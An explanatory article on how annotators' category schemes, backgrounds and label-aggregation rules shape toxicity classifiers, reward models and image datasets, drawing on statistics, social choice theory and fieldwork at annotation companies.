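# Who labels the data: how annotators' categories and perspectives shape AI models

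## How human labels are made and how they reach a model

Data labelling means recording human judgments about texts, images or other material so that a machine-learning model can learn to reproduce them. The people who make these judgments, called annotators, include crowd workers on online platforms, contractors, medical specialists and sometimes members of the public. A label is the judgment an annotator records about one item, such as "offensive", "pneumonia" or "answer A is better". When a filter hides a comment or a chatbot declines a request, labels like these are often part of the reason.

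Most labelling projects are designed on the assumption that each item has one right label, which annotators sometimes get wrong. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this long-standing assumption with a newer "perspectivist" approach, which treats differences between annotators as information worth keeping. The dispute matters in practice because someone has to choose the available labels and the people who assign them. Both choices reflect a view of the world, which a team may not notice if all its members share it.

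### From a message to a set of labels

For example, a company that runs an online forum might want a model that detects abuse and include this message in a batch for labelling: "You parked across two spaces again, you absolute donkey. See you at eight." The first sentence contains an insult, but the second suggests that the two people are friends.

The company, as the client, first needs a category scheme, which is the fixed set of labels an annotator may choose from, with the definitions and examples in the instructions. Clients usually write the scheme themselves. Suppose this one offers "toxic" and "not toxic". *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) defines toxic language as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The donkey message fits the first half of that definition but probably not the second.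 Since the scheme has no label for friendly rudeness, every annotator has to label the message either "toxic" or "not toxic".

The instructions also determine how much the annotator sees, which is often just the item itself. In the controlled experiments of *A Study Towards Contextual Understanding of Toxicity in Online Conversations*, annotators judged a higher proportion of comments toxic when they had contextual information. A client therefore cannot safely guess whether adding context will raise or lower that proportion, even though context might show that a comment was a joke.

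The client then collects labels from a group of people called the annotator pool. Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021) observe in *Whose Ground Truth?* that clients often select crowd workers on quality scores, with little regard for their knowledge or experience, while the platforms present workers as interchangeable. Fleisig and colleagues, however, cite a 2016 survey in which American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdwork platform, were disproportionately white and young. They also point out that platforms often set no limit on how many items one person may label, so a few prolific annotators can supply much of a dataset.

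Several annotators then label each item independently, if the budget allows. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) describes a single label per item as the standard practice, but uses three datasets that average about 7 labels per item (the politeness of texts), 50 (photographs) and 100 (whether one sentence follows from another). The forum company pays for five labels per item. The table shows invented answers from annotators A to E to the question "Is this toxic?"

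| Message | A | B | C | D | E | Majority vote | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks, that fixed it." | no | no | no | no | no | not toxic | 0.0 |
| "...you absolute donkey. See you at eight." | yes | yes | yes | no | no | toxic | 0.6 |
| "Nobody wants you here. Get out." | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | toxic | 1.0 |
| "Whoever wrote this should go back to school." | no | no | no | no | yes | not toxic | 0.2 |

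### Checking whether the annotators agree

A careful client measures agreement between annotators before using their labels, but the raw percentage can mislead. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives the example of data in which 95% of items belong to one category. Two annotators who assigned labels at random in those proportions would still agree on 90.5% of the items.

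Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among annotators, corrected for the agreement that chance would produce. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as 1 − Do/De, where Do is the disagreement among the annotators and De is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The measure works with any number of annotators and with missing labels.

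For a randomly chosen message in the table, two randomly chosen annotators disagree 25% of the time. Two labels drawn at random from all twenty (nine "yes", eleven "no") differ about 52% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.25/0.52, which is coincidentally also about 0.52. That is below 0.67, a threshold that Artstein and Poesio describe as accepted in their field, so a client who applied it would want better labels.

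Suppose the client gets high agreement by changing the annotators. Five people who all judged as A does would label the donkey message toxic, and five who all judged as D does would label it not toxic, but either group would produce an alpha of 1. High agreement can mean that the items are clear, as the first and third messages are, or that the annotators think alike, and the client cannot tell which from alpha. Artstein and Poesio make the same point with witnesses to an event, who "may well share the same prejudice" and be wrong together. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, adds that agreement can also be high because the guidelines are oversimplified or biased, or because tight deadlines push annotators towards superficial judgments. James also warns that a homogeneous group of experts may agree closely while amplifying the biases its members share.

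Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) distinguish errors, such as a misclick or a misread instruction, from label variation, which they use to mean differences between annotators' labels that are not all mistakes. They acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. The word "bias" adds to the difficulty because it can mean either statistical deviation or prejudice. An annotator whose labels are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but Fleisig and colleagues argue that this person may know more about the item than the others do, in which case the average could reflect prejudice.

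### Combining the labels and training a classifier

The client has five answers about the donkey message but usually wants one. Majority vote keeps only the label that most annotators chose for each item, so it labels the message "toxic" and discards the labels from D and E. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes single labels of this kind as the more common approach and notes that some projects also weight annotators by their estimated reliability. If a project estimates reliability from agreement with other annotators, the weighting will tend to further reduce the influence of those who often disagree with the majority.

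A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each category, here 0.6 for "toxic". In Civil Comments, a public dataset of about two million comments from news sites, each toxicity value is the fraction of annotators who assigned that label, according to Hugging Face's *Civil Comments* page. Jigsaw, the Google unit that added those values, also released the individual annotations. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that Jigsaw suggested weighting annotators by expertise or background might make models more accurate, but left the question to others.

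The choice between the two targets changes what a model learns. A classifier, which sorts items into categories, outputs a probability q that a message is toxic. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, commonly −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), where p is the target. Under majority vote, p is 1 for the donkey message, and the penalty keeps shrinking as q approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty. With the soft label, p is 0.6, and the penalty is smallest when q is also 0.6. Singh and colleagues argue that where people legitimately disagree, the spread of labels is the correct target. The forum must still choose a threshold for hiding messages. If it hides everything that scores above 0.5, the joke is hidden with either model; if it hides only what scores above 0.8, the joke stays up with the model trained on the soft label.

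Toxicity filters are one large family of such classifiers. A well-known example is Jigsaw's Perspective, which publishers have used to screen comments. Its last day will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Image recognition models are built the same way, from labels that name what a photograph shows. Fleisig and colleagues mention disagreement even over whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". In medical grading, specialists assign scans or records to a diagnosis or a grade of severity, and James notes that experts in medical imaging also differ from one another. In all of these uses, the product has the same categories as the labels, so a classifier with two categories, such as toxic and non-toxic, cannot label a message rude but friendly.

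### Training a chat model on preferences

Chat models use labels differently. A developer first trains a model on a huge body of text, then fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Part of the fine-tuning usually relies on preference data, records of which model answers people rated higher.

Suppose a user pastes the donkey message into a chatbot and asks for an equally rude reply. The model produces two answers, one that plays along and one that declines to insult anybody, and annotators choose the better one. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets of such pairs. For MultiPref, four annotators compared each of 10,000 pairs and marked whether their favourite was slightly or significantly better. For HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer in 12,000 pairs for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Leaving aside pairs on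 which nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about the better answer in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Refusals were one source of disagreement. But major public preference datasets contain either one annotator's choice or one merged label per pair, as Xu and colleagues point out.

Developers often next train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r1 − r2)). That probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 75% when answer 1 scores about 1.1 higher. The developer adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the annotators' choices, then fine-tunes the chat model to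 produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for differing too much from its starting version.

If three of four annotators prefer the playful reply, a gap of 1.1 between the two replies' reward scores fits their choices exactly. After majority vote the pair looks unanimous, and training pushes the model to widen the gap without limit. By this arithmetic, keeping all four labels should help, but it may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models gave much the same gaps to pairs that annotators disagreed on as to pairs they agreed on, even when trained on every annotator's label.

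Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and fine-tunes the chat model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, with larger adjustments where the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues derive it from the same objective as the two-stage recipe. In effect, the chat model provides its own reward, which depends on how much more likely an answer has become than it was under the starting model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that DPO is appealing because a reliable reward model is hard to train and a poor one can badly affect the result. Annotators still influence the model, because both methods take their choices as the evidence of what a good answer is. Neither method has a step that would reveal that all the choices came from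 people with one outlook.

### Three places where one outlook can enter

Labels can reflect a single outlook because of the category scheme, the annotator pool or the rule for combining labels. Fixing one does not fix the other two.

The category scheme is written first and limits every later step. If the people who wrote the forum's scheme never insult their friends, they may not think to include a label for banter, and annotators of any background would still have to choose between "toxic" and "not toxic". Annotators may not object to the scheme. Denton and colleagues report that annotators tend to see the client as better informed and try to judge ambiguous items as the client would.

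A pool of annotators can be one-sided even when the labeling scheme is good. Five annotators like A would give the model the opposite labels from five like D, though both groups would apply the same definition in good faith. Outsiders can seldom check for this because developers rarely disclose who their annotators are.

The rule for combining labels can undo careful recruitment. The forum's five annotators differ about the donkey message, and a majority vote passes on only the view of three of them. Fleisig and colleagues cite evidence that merged labels agree disproportionately with white annotators, as one would expect when the largest group in a pool usually wins the vote. Other rules favour other people. If the forum hid every message that even one annotator objected to, E alone would decide whether the remark about going back to school was hidden. An experiment that recruits a more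 varied pool and then takes a majority vote is therefore a weak test of the effect of variety.

### What "diverse" can mean

A client who wants a diverse pool of annotators may mean varied demographics, such as age, gender, ethnicity or nationality, or varied opinions and experience. A pool can have one without the other. Annotators of different ages and ethnicities might all have learned to read messages the same way in the same university department, while a group of men of the same age from one town might include a forum moderator, a victim of online harassment and someone who regularly trades insults with friends.

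Annotators' demographic traits and experiences can both shift their labels. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, the odds that a participant rated a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high if the participant identified as LGBTQ+, with other factors held constant. The odds were 0.78 times as high for people who regularly saw others become targets of toxic content, possibly because they had grown used to it. No single trait or experience determined how a participant interpreted a comment. Fleisig and colleagues describe a similar mixture in work on hate speech. Race, social media habits and whether a person considered toxic content online a problem all helped predict annotators' labels, but gender and education did not.

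It is easier to recruit annotators for demographic variety than for varied experience. A client can ask about age on a form and set quotas, but recruiting for experience requires knowing beforehand which experience is relevant to the task. Denton and colleagues describe a project labelling Twitter images from young people in Chicago gangs, where recognising signs of violence took knowledge of local language and gang activity that a demographic quota would not guarantee. For the donkey message, the relevant experience may just be having friends who talk like that. Fleisig and colleagues support recruiting across demographic groups even when the groups mostly agree, because people from different backgrounds should have a say and a trait that makes no difference on most items may matter on a few.

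## Theory: how narrow categories and narrow teams bias labels

A trait that hardly helps to predict one annotator's label can still shift the average of many. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, explain this by splitting each label into three parts:

label = item baseline + group-specific shift + individual residual

A label of "offensive" counts as 1 and "not offensive" as 0, so the average of several labels is the share of annotators who took offence. The item baseline is the share of a broad pool of people who would take offence at the message. The group-specific shift is how much people with the annotator's background differ from that baseline. The residual is whatever remains, such as the effect of a bad mood or an unusual sense of humour, and it averages zero among people with the same background.

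The shift depends on the message as well as the group. In one dataset that Wang and colleagues used, annotators from Japan were generally less likely than others to call a text offensive. Yet a Japanese annotator was offended by one text on a historically sensitive topic, although most annotators found the text harmless. A client therefore cannot correct for a one-sided pool of annotators by adding a fixed amount to every average.

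### What more annotators can average out

Suppose n annotators label a message independently and each residual has variance σ². The sum of the residuals then has variance nσ². Averaging divides the sum by n, which divides its variance by n² and leaves σ²/n. With 100 annotators, the average residual has a hundredth of the variance of a single residual.

Where groups differ, their shifts balance out only if the pool has the same mix of groups as the population. Say the average label is a in group A and b in group B. If A makes up a share s of the pool, the pool's expected average is sa + (1 − s)b. If A makes up a share w of the population, the population's average is wa + (1 − w)b. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the bias of the pool:

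bias = (s − w) × (a − b) = (pool share − population share) × (difference between groups)

This formula does not include the number of annotators, so hiring more people in the same proportions does not change the bias.

For example, suppose 40% of group A and 60% of group B find a message offensive, and the population is half A and half B. Half of the population then finds it offensive, so the labels have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average is 0.1 from the overall average, which contributes 0.1² = 0.01, so group membership explains only 4% of the variance. This is realistic, since no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% in the datasets that Wang and colleagues examined. Two people from the same group would agree about this message 52% of the time, and two people from different groups 48% of the time, a difference few clients would notice.

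Now suppose the client's pool is 90% group A. The expected share of "offensive" labels is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 42%, which is 8 percentage points too low. The table shows what happens as the client adds annotators from this pool.

| Annotators | Typical noise in the soft label | Chance that the majority vote is "offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 35% |
| 25 | 0.10 | 21% |
| 101 | 0.05 | 5% |

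With a balanced pool, the majority vote would be equally likely to go either way at any of these sizes, which fairly reflects an evenly divided population. With the skewed pool, adding annotators makes a "not offensive" majority more and more certain. A client who repeated the vote with another 101 people from the same pool would almost always get the same answer, and could easily mistake that agreement for reliability.

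The soft label does better because it settles at 0.42 instead of 0, but that is still 0.08 below 0.50. Its expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance of the noise, so for the skewed pool it can never fall below 0.08² = 0.0064. Forty annotators from a balanced pool have an expected squared error of 0.25/40 = 0.00625, which is lower than any number of annotators from the skewed pool can achieve.

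A client who has recorded each annotator's group can also reweight the labels by averaging within each group and then combining the averages by population share. This removes the bias but relies heavily on a few people. In a pool of 101 with ten annotators from group B, those ten would determine half the result. Reweighting is impossible if the pool has nobody from B.

### Choosing the population to match

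The bias formula uses a group's share of the population, so someone has to decide which population counts. If 80% of the forum's users belonged to group B, 56% of users would find the message offensive, and a half-and-half pool would underestimate that by 6 percentage points. In *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021) distinguish several meanings of diversity, which call for different pools. A representative pool matches a chosen population, while an egalitarian pool has equal numbers from each group. A "normic" pool gives extra places to people whom dominant groups have excluded. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga suggest that a normic pool may suit hate speech, because the people it targets may recognise demeaning terms that the majority uses without noticing.

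Matching a population is also the wrong aim if a question has a correct answer that most people do not know. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) breaks labels down differently, into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the annotator and random variation between occasions. In one of its examples, an annotator without medical knowledge always labels as false the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. If most of the population would do the same, a perfectly representative pool has no bias by the formula above but still gives the wrong label. The paper therefore distinguishes tasks with one shared truth from tasks in which each annotator may have a different true answer. The population average is a sensible target only for the second kind, and even then a client might have reasons to prefer a different target.

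### When annotators make the same mistakes

The σ²/n result assumes that annotators' errors are independent. People who learned the task from the same trainer, or who all misread the same slang, will tend to be wrong about the same items. If each annotator's errors have variance σ² and any two annotators' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The variance of the sum of n errors is the sum of n individual variances, each σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the formula above for the variance of the average. With ten annotators and ρ = 0.3, this variance is 0.37σ², compared with 0.10σ² for independent errors. It cannot fall below 0.30σ², however many annotators the client adds.

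Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, converts the same formula into an effective number of judges, n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. The ten annotators in this example are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones. In Arbuzov's own, more extreme example, twelve evaluators whose training gives their biases a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators. Averaging still removes their momentary noise, so the panel appears more reliable than one member but is almost as biased.

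Real forecasts follow this pattern closely. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) averaged the predictions of randomly chosen participants in a long-running survey of professional forecasters in the United States. Most of the gain came from the first five to ten people. After that, the mean squared error levelled off at about 80% of a single forecaster's for economic growth and about 60% for inflation, which in this formula means the forecasters' errors had correlations of roughly 0.8 and 0.6. Annotators' errors are probably less correlated, because labelling tasks seldom have anything comparable to an unexpected recession, which makes every economist wrong at once.

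A mixed team helps when it lowers the average correlation between annotators' errors. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each of two groups and zero between them. Averaging labels from five annotators in each group then gives an error variance of 0.22σ², compared with 0.37σ² for ten annotators from one group. If the correlation between the groups is also 0.3, perhaps because everyone works from the same misleading instructions, the mixed team does no better than the uniform one.

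Mixing can make labels worse if the new annotators are much less accurate. In the example with no correlation between groups, the team of five and five beats the uniform team of ten as long as the newcomers' error variance is less than about 2.4 times the original group's. The limit is 1.6 times for a team of two and 3 times for a very large team. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* shows more generally that a small forecasting group should consist mostly of the most accurate type of person, and a large one mostly of the type whose members' errors have the lowest covariance. Labelling projects usually have only a few annotators per item, so by this reasoning accuracy should matter more to them than to a large survey.

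Fazelpour and De-Arteaga expect little benefit from diversity when a task is easy or consists of prescribed steps, because people then have no chance to use their different knowledge. Some of the advantages they describe also depend on discussion, so annotators who label alone cannot benefit from them. When socially mixed groups talk, their members are less likely to assume that others share their knowledge, and they feel less pressure to agree.

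A client also may not be able to make up for a narrow pool by asking its members to judge on behalf of others. According to *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), people who estimate their own group's views tend to assume that others like them think as they do. This typically increases the variance of their errors, including the part that averaging cannot remove.

### Training on more of the same labels

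Biased labels cause a further problem when a developer uses them both to train a model and to check it. In *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) define label bias as a mismatch between the recorded label and what the developer wants to predict, occurring at different rates in different groups. They studied it in active learning, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses the next examples to label.

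Li and colleagues' simulation used 1994 US census records that show whether a person earned more than $50,000. About a third of the men did, but only a tenth of the women. They supposed that a developer was using income as a stand-in for a trait, such as skill, on which women and men were equal. To create the "true" labels, they changed the labels of randomly chosen women from negative to positive until the two rates matched. They then trained models on the original income labels, starting with ten people and adding up to 200 more.

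One of the algorithms was meant to select examples that would narrow the accuracy gap between groups. By the income labels, the model was more accurate for women than for men, and the algorithm seemed to work because this gap shrank as labels accumulated. But when judged by the simulated true labels, the model was less accurate for women, and the gap grew. A developer relying on the income labels would therefore have been trying to help men, even though the model was less accurate for women. A likely reason the gap grew is that more data let the model reproduce the income pattern more closely, including the misleading part.

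Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with human labels. They took 1,471 tweets, each labeled by about ten crowd workers, and measured how much each worker's accuracy differed between tweets in African American English and other tweets. To create a biased set of labels, they kept only the label from the worker with the largest difference for each tweet. Their reference labels were earlier majority votes by annotators who had been told to consider context. When the algorithm selected the tweets it classified with the least confidence for labeling, the accuracy gap moved towards zero when measured on the biased labels but widened when measured on the reference labels. A developer comparing five selection methods on the biased labels could have chosen this one as the fairest even though it was the least fair.

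These experiments show that more data can make a model less fair, but not how often this happens. By design, the census simulation included the mismatch, and the tweet experiment used the worst available annotator for each item. However, Li and colleagues point out that the reference labels for the tweets may contain some of the same bias, in which case the true gap was larger than they measured.

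### Distinctions missing from the labels

In the census simulation, the model would have gone wrong even if every income label had been correct, because income was not what the developer wanted to know. Li and colleagues call this a construct gap. Their real-world example is an American healthcare algorithm that used patients' costs to estimate their medical needs. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with similar needs, so the algorithm gave priority to white patients who were healthier than the Black patients it passed over, and more accurate billing records would not have corrected this.

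A category scheme creates a similar gap when it merges things that the client later needs to tell apart. On the forum, "toxic" covers both hostility and rude jokes between friends. Let h be the probability that careful annotators would call a message hostile, and f the probability that they would call it friendly rudeness. If they have to label both "toxic", the share of "toxic" labels is h + f. A message with h = 0.8 and f = 0.1 gets the same soft label, 0.9, as a message with h = 0.1 and f = 0.8. Using a thousand annotators would give a precise estimate of the 0.9 but no information about how it divides between h and f.

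The text of a message may still contain clues that separate jokes from threats, and a language model that has read millions of conversations might well be able to use them. But training on the "toxic" labels would teach it to give both the same score, and somebody would have to provide new labels before it could learn to hide only the threats. Disagreement among annotators can also reveal a little of what the scheme leaves out, as the split over the donkey message did, but a mild, sincere insult that some people shrug off could produce the same soft label.

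A client who starts with separate labels for hostility and banter can combine them later, but splitting a single "toxic" label means paying to have the messages labelled again. This is a reason to collect finer categories when in doubt, though each extra category gives annotators another boundary to disagree about.

Preference data can merge distinctions as well. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, annotators chose the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained reward models on each half and on both together, and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The reward model trained on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher for 4% of the prompts, the one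 trained on helpfulness for 52%, and the one trained on both for 25%. The combined data recorded which answer was "better" but not which criterion the annotator had used. Training only on the harmlessness labels would not have solved the problem, because that reward model was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers to ordinary prompts.

### How reward models combine conflicting preferences

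The Bradley-Terry formula given earlier for the reward model assumes that everyone shares one set of scores and that disagreement is random. When annotators have different tastes, training still has to combine those tastes into a single set of scores.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to people's preferences ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate against the alternatives equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda count. The predicted rate rises with the answer's score, so answers with higher Borda counts must have higher scores.

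Borda count can select an option other than the majority's first choice. Suppose the chatbot has three possible replies to the user who wants to answer the donkey message: a playful insult, a mild tease and a refusal. Three of five annotators rank them in that order. The other two dislike insults and rank the mild tease first, the refusal second and the playful insult last.

| Reply | Preferred to playful insult | Preferred to mild tease | Preferred to refusal | Borda count |
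|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playful insult | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mild tease | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these figures gives a reward model that scores the mild tease highest, although most annotators put the playful insult first. The model predicts a 58% chance that a person will prefer the tease to the insult, but 60% of the annotators prefer the insult.

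The result depends on details that a client might never examine. Without the refusal, the playful insult would win by 60% to 40%, so the ranking of two answers can depend on what else the chatbot generated. The insult gets the highest Borda count only if more than two thirds of the pool rank the replies as the majority does here, so it would win in a pool where 70% did. The three annotators in the majority could also make their favourite win by falsely claiming to like the mild tease least.

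It is debatable whether the mild tease is the wrong choice. Nobody ranks it last, and Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers, though critics complain that this rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists as a known fault that the rule can reject an answer that beats every rival head to head. Developers adopt one side of this argument even if they have never considered it.

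Taking a majority vote on each pair before training changes the rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of contests they win. The playful insult wins both of its contests, so it comes first. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects take such votes. The reward model is then trained without the information that two of the five annotators liked the insult least. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the general point that combining valid but conflicting judgments determines which interpretations remain in the data a system learns from.

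The proof assumes unlimited data and a separately adjustable score for every answer. Real reward models must score new answers by their resemblance to old ones, which introduces other errors. Halpern and colleagues discuss a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can rank two answers in the wrong order even when all annotators agree on which is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that DPO has the same problem of combining preferences, because it has no theory of whose preferences should count.

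Borda count can also override a minority with far more at stake than everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it gives users an average benefit of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points. But the answer that mentions it wins only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it about 1.4 lower than the one that doesn't. The gap would be the same if each low-income student gained 2,000 points. A pool of annotators that matched the chatbot's users exactly would not change this, because the labels don't record how much each person cares.

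Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no training method can always tell which answer has the higher average benefit, however many comparisons it uses. They also warn against giving more weight to strong preferences, since that could let a few people with extreme views determine what the chatbot does.

Collecting slightly more from each annotator may help. With one comparison per person, a population indifferent between two answers produces the same data as one in which half the people strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other. Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to work out the mix of preferences in the population. The developer would have to record which comparisons came from the same person.

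## Fieldwork and interviews: who decides the categories

Labelling teams in commercial projects seldom write the category scheme, so they can seldom build their own outlook into it. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two companies that label images for clients, and found that the categories almost always came from the client.

Miceli and colleagues observed projects at two annotation companies. One, in Buenos Aires, employed about 200 people, mostly young and from very poor neighbourhoods, at the legal minimum wage of $1.70 an hour. The other, in Sofia, had about 60 freelance annotators, nearly all of them refugees and migrants from the Middle East, who were paid per picture. The researchers conducted 24 interviews, including some with managers of annotation companies in Iraq, Kenya and India and with staff of a Berlin firm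 that uses labelled images.

### Categories that seem obvious

In one of the Sofia projects, a Bulgarian client wanted labelled photographs for facial recognition on mobile phones. Its emailed instructions asked annotators to draw a box around each face and record the person's sex, age and ethnicity. The options for sex were male and female. People aged 65 and over were labelled "old". The ethnicities were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican, which left no category for people from the Middle East unless they counted as "Caucasian".

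The annotators came from the Middle East themselves, yet the project's manager could not remember anyone asking a question about it. When the interviewer doubted that a photograph could show whether someone was over 65, the manager zoomed in on the skin around the eyes and said everything was clear.

Miceli and colleagues explain such reactions with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose a classification that other people then accept as natural. Annotators mostly found the client's categories self-evident, and when in doubt they assumed the client knew best. A reviewer in Buenos Aires recalled being sure of her interpretation on one project until the client rejected it, and she concluded that she had been wrong. Annotators usually took their questions to a superior instead of discussing them with each other. Both managers and annotators defined quality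 as doing what the client expected.

These habits make agreement between annotators harder to interpret. When annotators in Sofia produced visibly different labels, managers called them in for what the founder described as "alignment meetings". A high Krippendorff's alpha after such a meeting may only show that the annotators have learned the client's interpretation.

The evidence that clients wrote the categories is stronger than the evidence that annotators believed in them. Many of the Sofia annotators spoke limited English, the language of the interviews, and the founder had helped select them. An annotator who said "It's easy" may have lacked the English to say more, or may not have wanted to say more to a visitor the boss had let in. Miceli and colleagues also chose companies with clear hierarchies and vulnerable workers partly because they expected power to be more visible there. Some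 annotators also had a practical reason to like strict instructions, which helped them meet short deadlines.

### When annotators wrote the scheme

A large corporation in Buenos Aires was testing several annotation companies before choosing one. It asked each company to count and classify the vehicles entering a petrol station, and let each decide which categories to use.

Three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst worked together on an hour of video. They agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks as they went. They wondered whether an SUV was a car, and whether ambulances and police cars needed their own categories. The answers depended on what the client valued, which the team could only guess. The quality analyst said they tried to put themselves in the client's shoes.

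Letting annotators write the scheme is not enough to produce good categories, because they also need to know what the categories are for. Someone planning fuel deliveries may not need to distinguish police cars from other cars, but the difference can matter for a self-driving vehicle. For *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) interviewed an annotator whose trainers had warned that labelling a police car as an ordinary car could lead to a crash. Similarly, if the petrol station team had counted ambulances as vans, a model could not have learned to count ambulances from its labels.

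Miceli and Posada describe what is probably the same project. They add that the client wanted the category names in "neutral" Spanish, so the team had to work out which of its everyday Argentine words the client would consider neutral. Of the many projects they observed at the company, this was the only one in which annotators helped write the scheme.

### What clients take for granted

Miceli and Posada collected 210 sets of instructions and conducted 55 interviews between 2019 and 2021, at the Buenos Aires company and among Venezuelans who worked for three online platforms. Some of the interviews also appear in the 2020 study, so the two studies are not independent. But the instructions are direct evidence of what clients asked for and don't depend on what an annotator was willing to tell a researcher.

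Several schemes relied on assumptions that are natural in the United States but odd elsewhere. Others reflected what the client wanted to sell. The last column of the table is an inference from the definitions.

| Label | How the client used it | What the labels would not teach a model to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| "Foreign language" | Any language except English | Spanish and Chinese |
| "Mail truck" | All the examples were US Postal Service vehicles | An Argentine post van and any other delivery van |
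| "Building awareness" | Posts that inform people about a brand, product or business | A political appeal and a holiday diary, since neither counts |
| "Other", as an alternative to "male" and "female" | Boxes that contain no face | People who are neither male nor female and people who are |

None of these choices is necessarily a mistake. A company that delivers parcels only in Ohio may never need to recognise an Argentine post van. Problems arise when somebody uses the labels for another purpose or in another country, where "foreign language" could cover nearly everything people write.

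A project on street scenes had a more serious omission. The client first told annotators to label people sitting on the ground, a bench or a ledge as "pedestrian", but gave no rule for people lying down. A later update added the label "pedestrian lying down" for anyone lying on a bench, or sitting or lying on the ground. Miceli and Posada infer that the client had overlooked people who sleep on the street. Under the first instructions, an annotator who labeled everyone a pedestrian would have given a sleeping person the same label as someone about to cross the road. The update separated those two cases but gave people sitting on the ground the same label as people lying on it.

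Unlike the annotators in Sofia, many of the Venezuelans noticed that the categories were strange. One kept mislabelling pictures of bathrooms because the client's scheme had a different label for what she called a shower. Another, who labelled hate speech, said the client would not count a demand to kick Latinos out as hateful, although a Latino would read it differently.

The annotators usually followed the instructions anyway. Platforms measured accuracy by agreement with the client's answers and could ban annotators whose accuracy was low. A banned annotator could lose money already earned. The interviewees made about $20 a week on average, when the Venezuelan minimum wage was about $1 a month. All three platforms had a fixed menu of labels, though one had a space for comments.

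The platforms apparently also compared annotators' answers and treated the most common one as correct. Annotators responded by writing guides that helped their colleagues stay with the majority. A client who then measured agreement would be assuming that the annotators had judged each item independently, when some had worked from the same guide.

### Labels for people

Sometimes the categories come from people who have nothing to do with the project. ImageNet, a dataset of 14 million pictures that led to several breakthroughs in image recognition, took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning. The ImageNet team searched the web for pictures of each noun. Crowd workers on Mechanical Turk then saw one noun at a time, with its definition, and clicked on the pictures that matched, but they had no way to reject a category.

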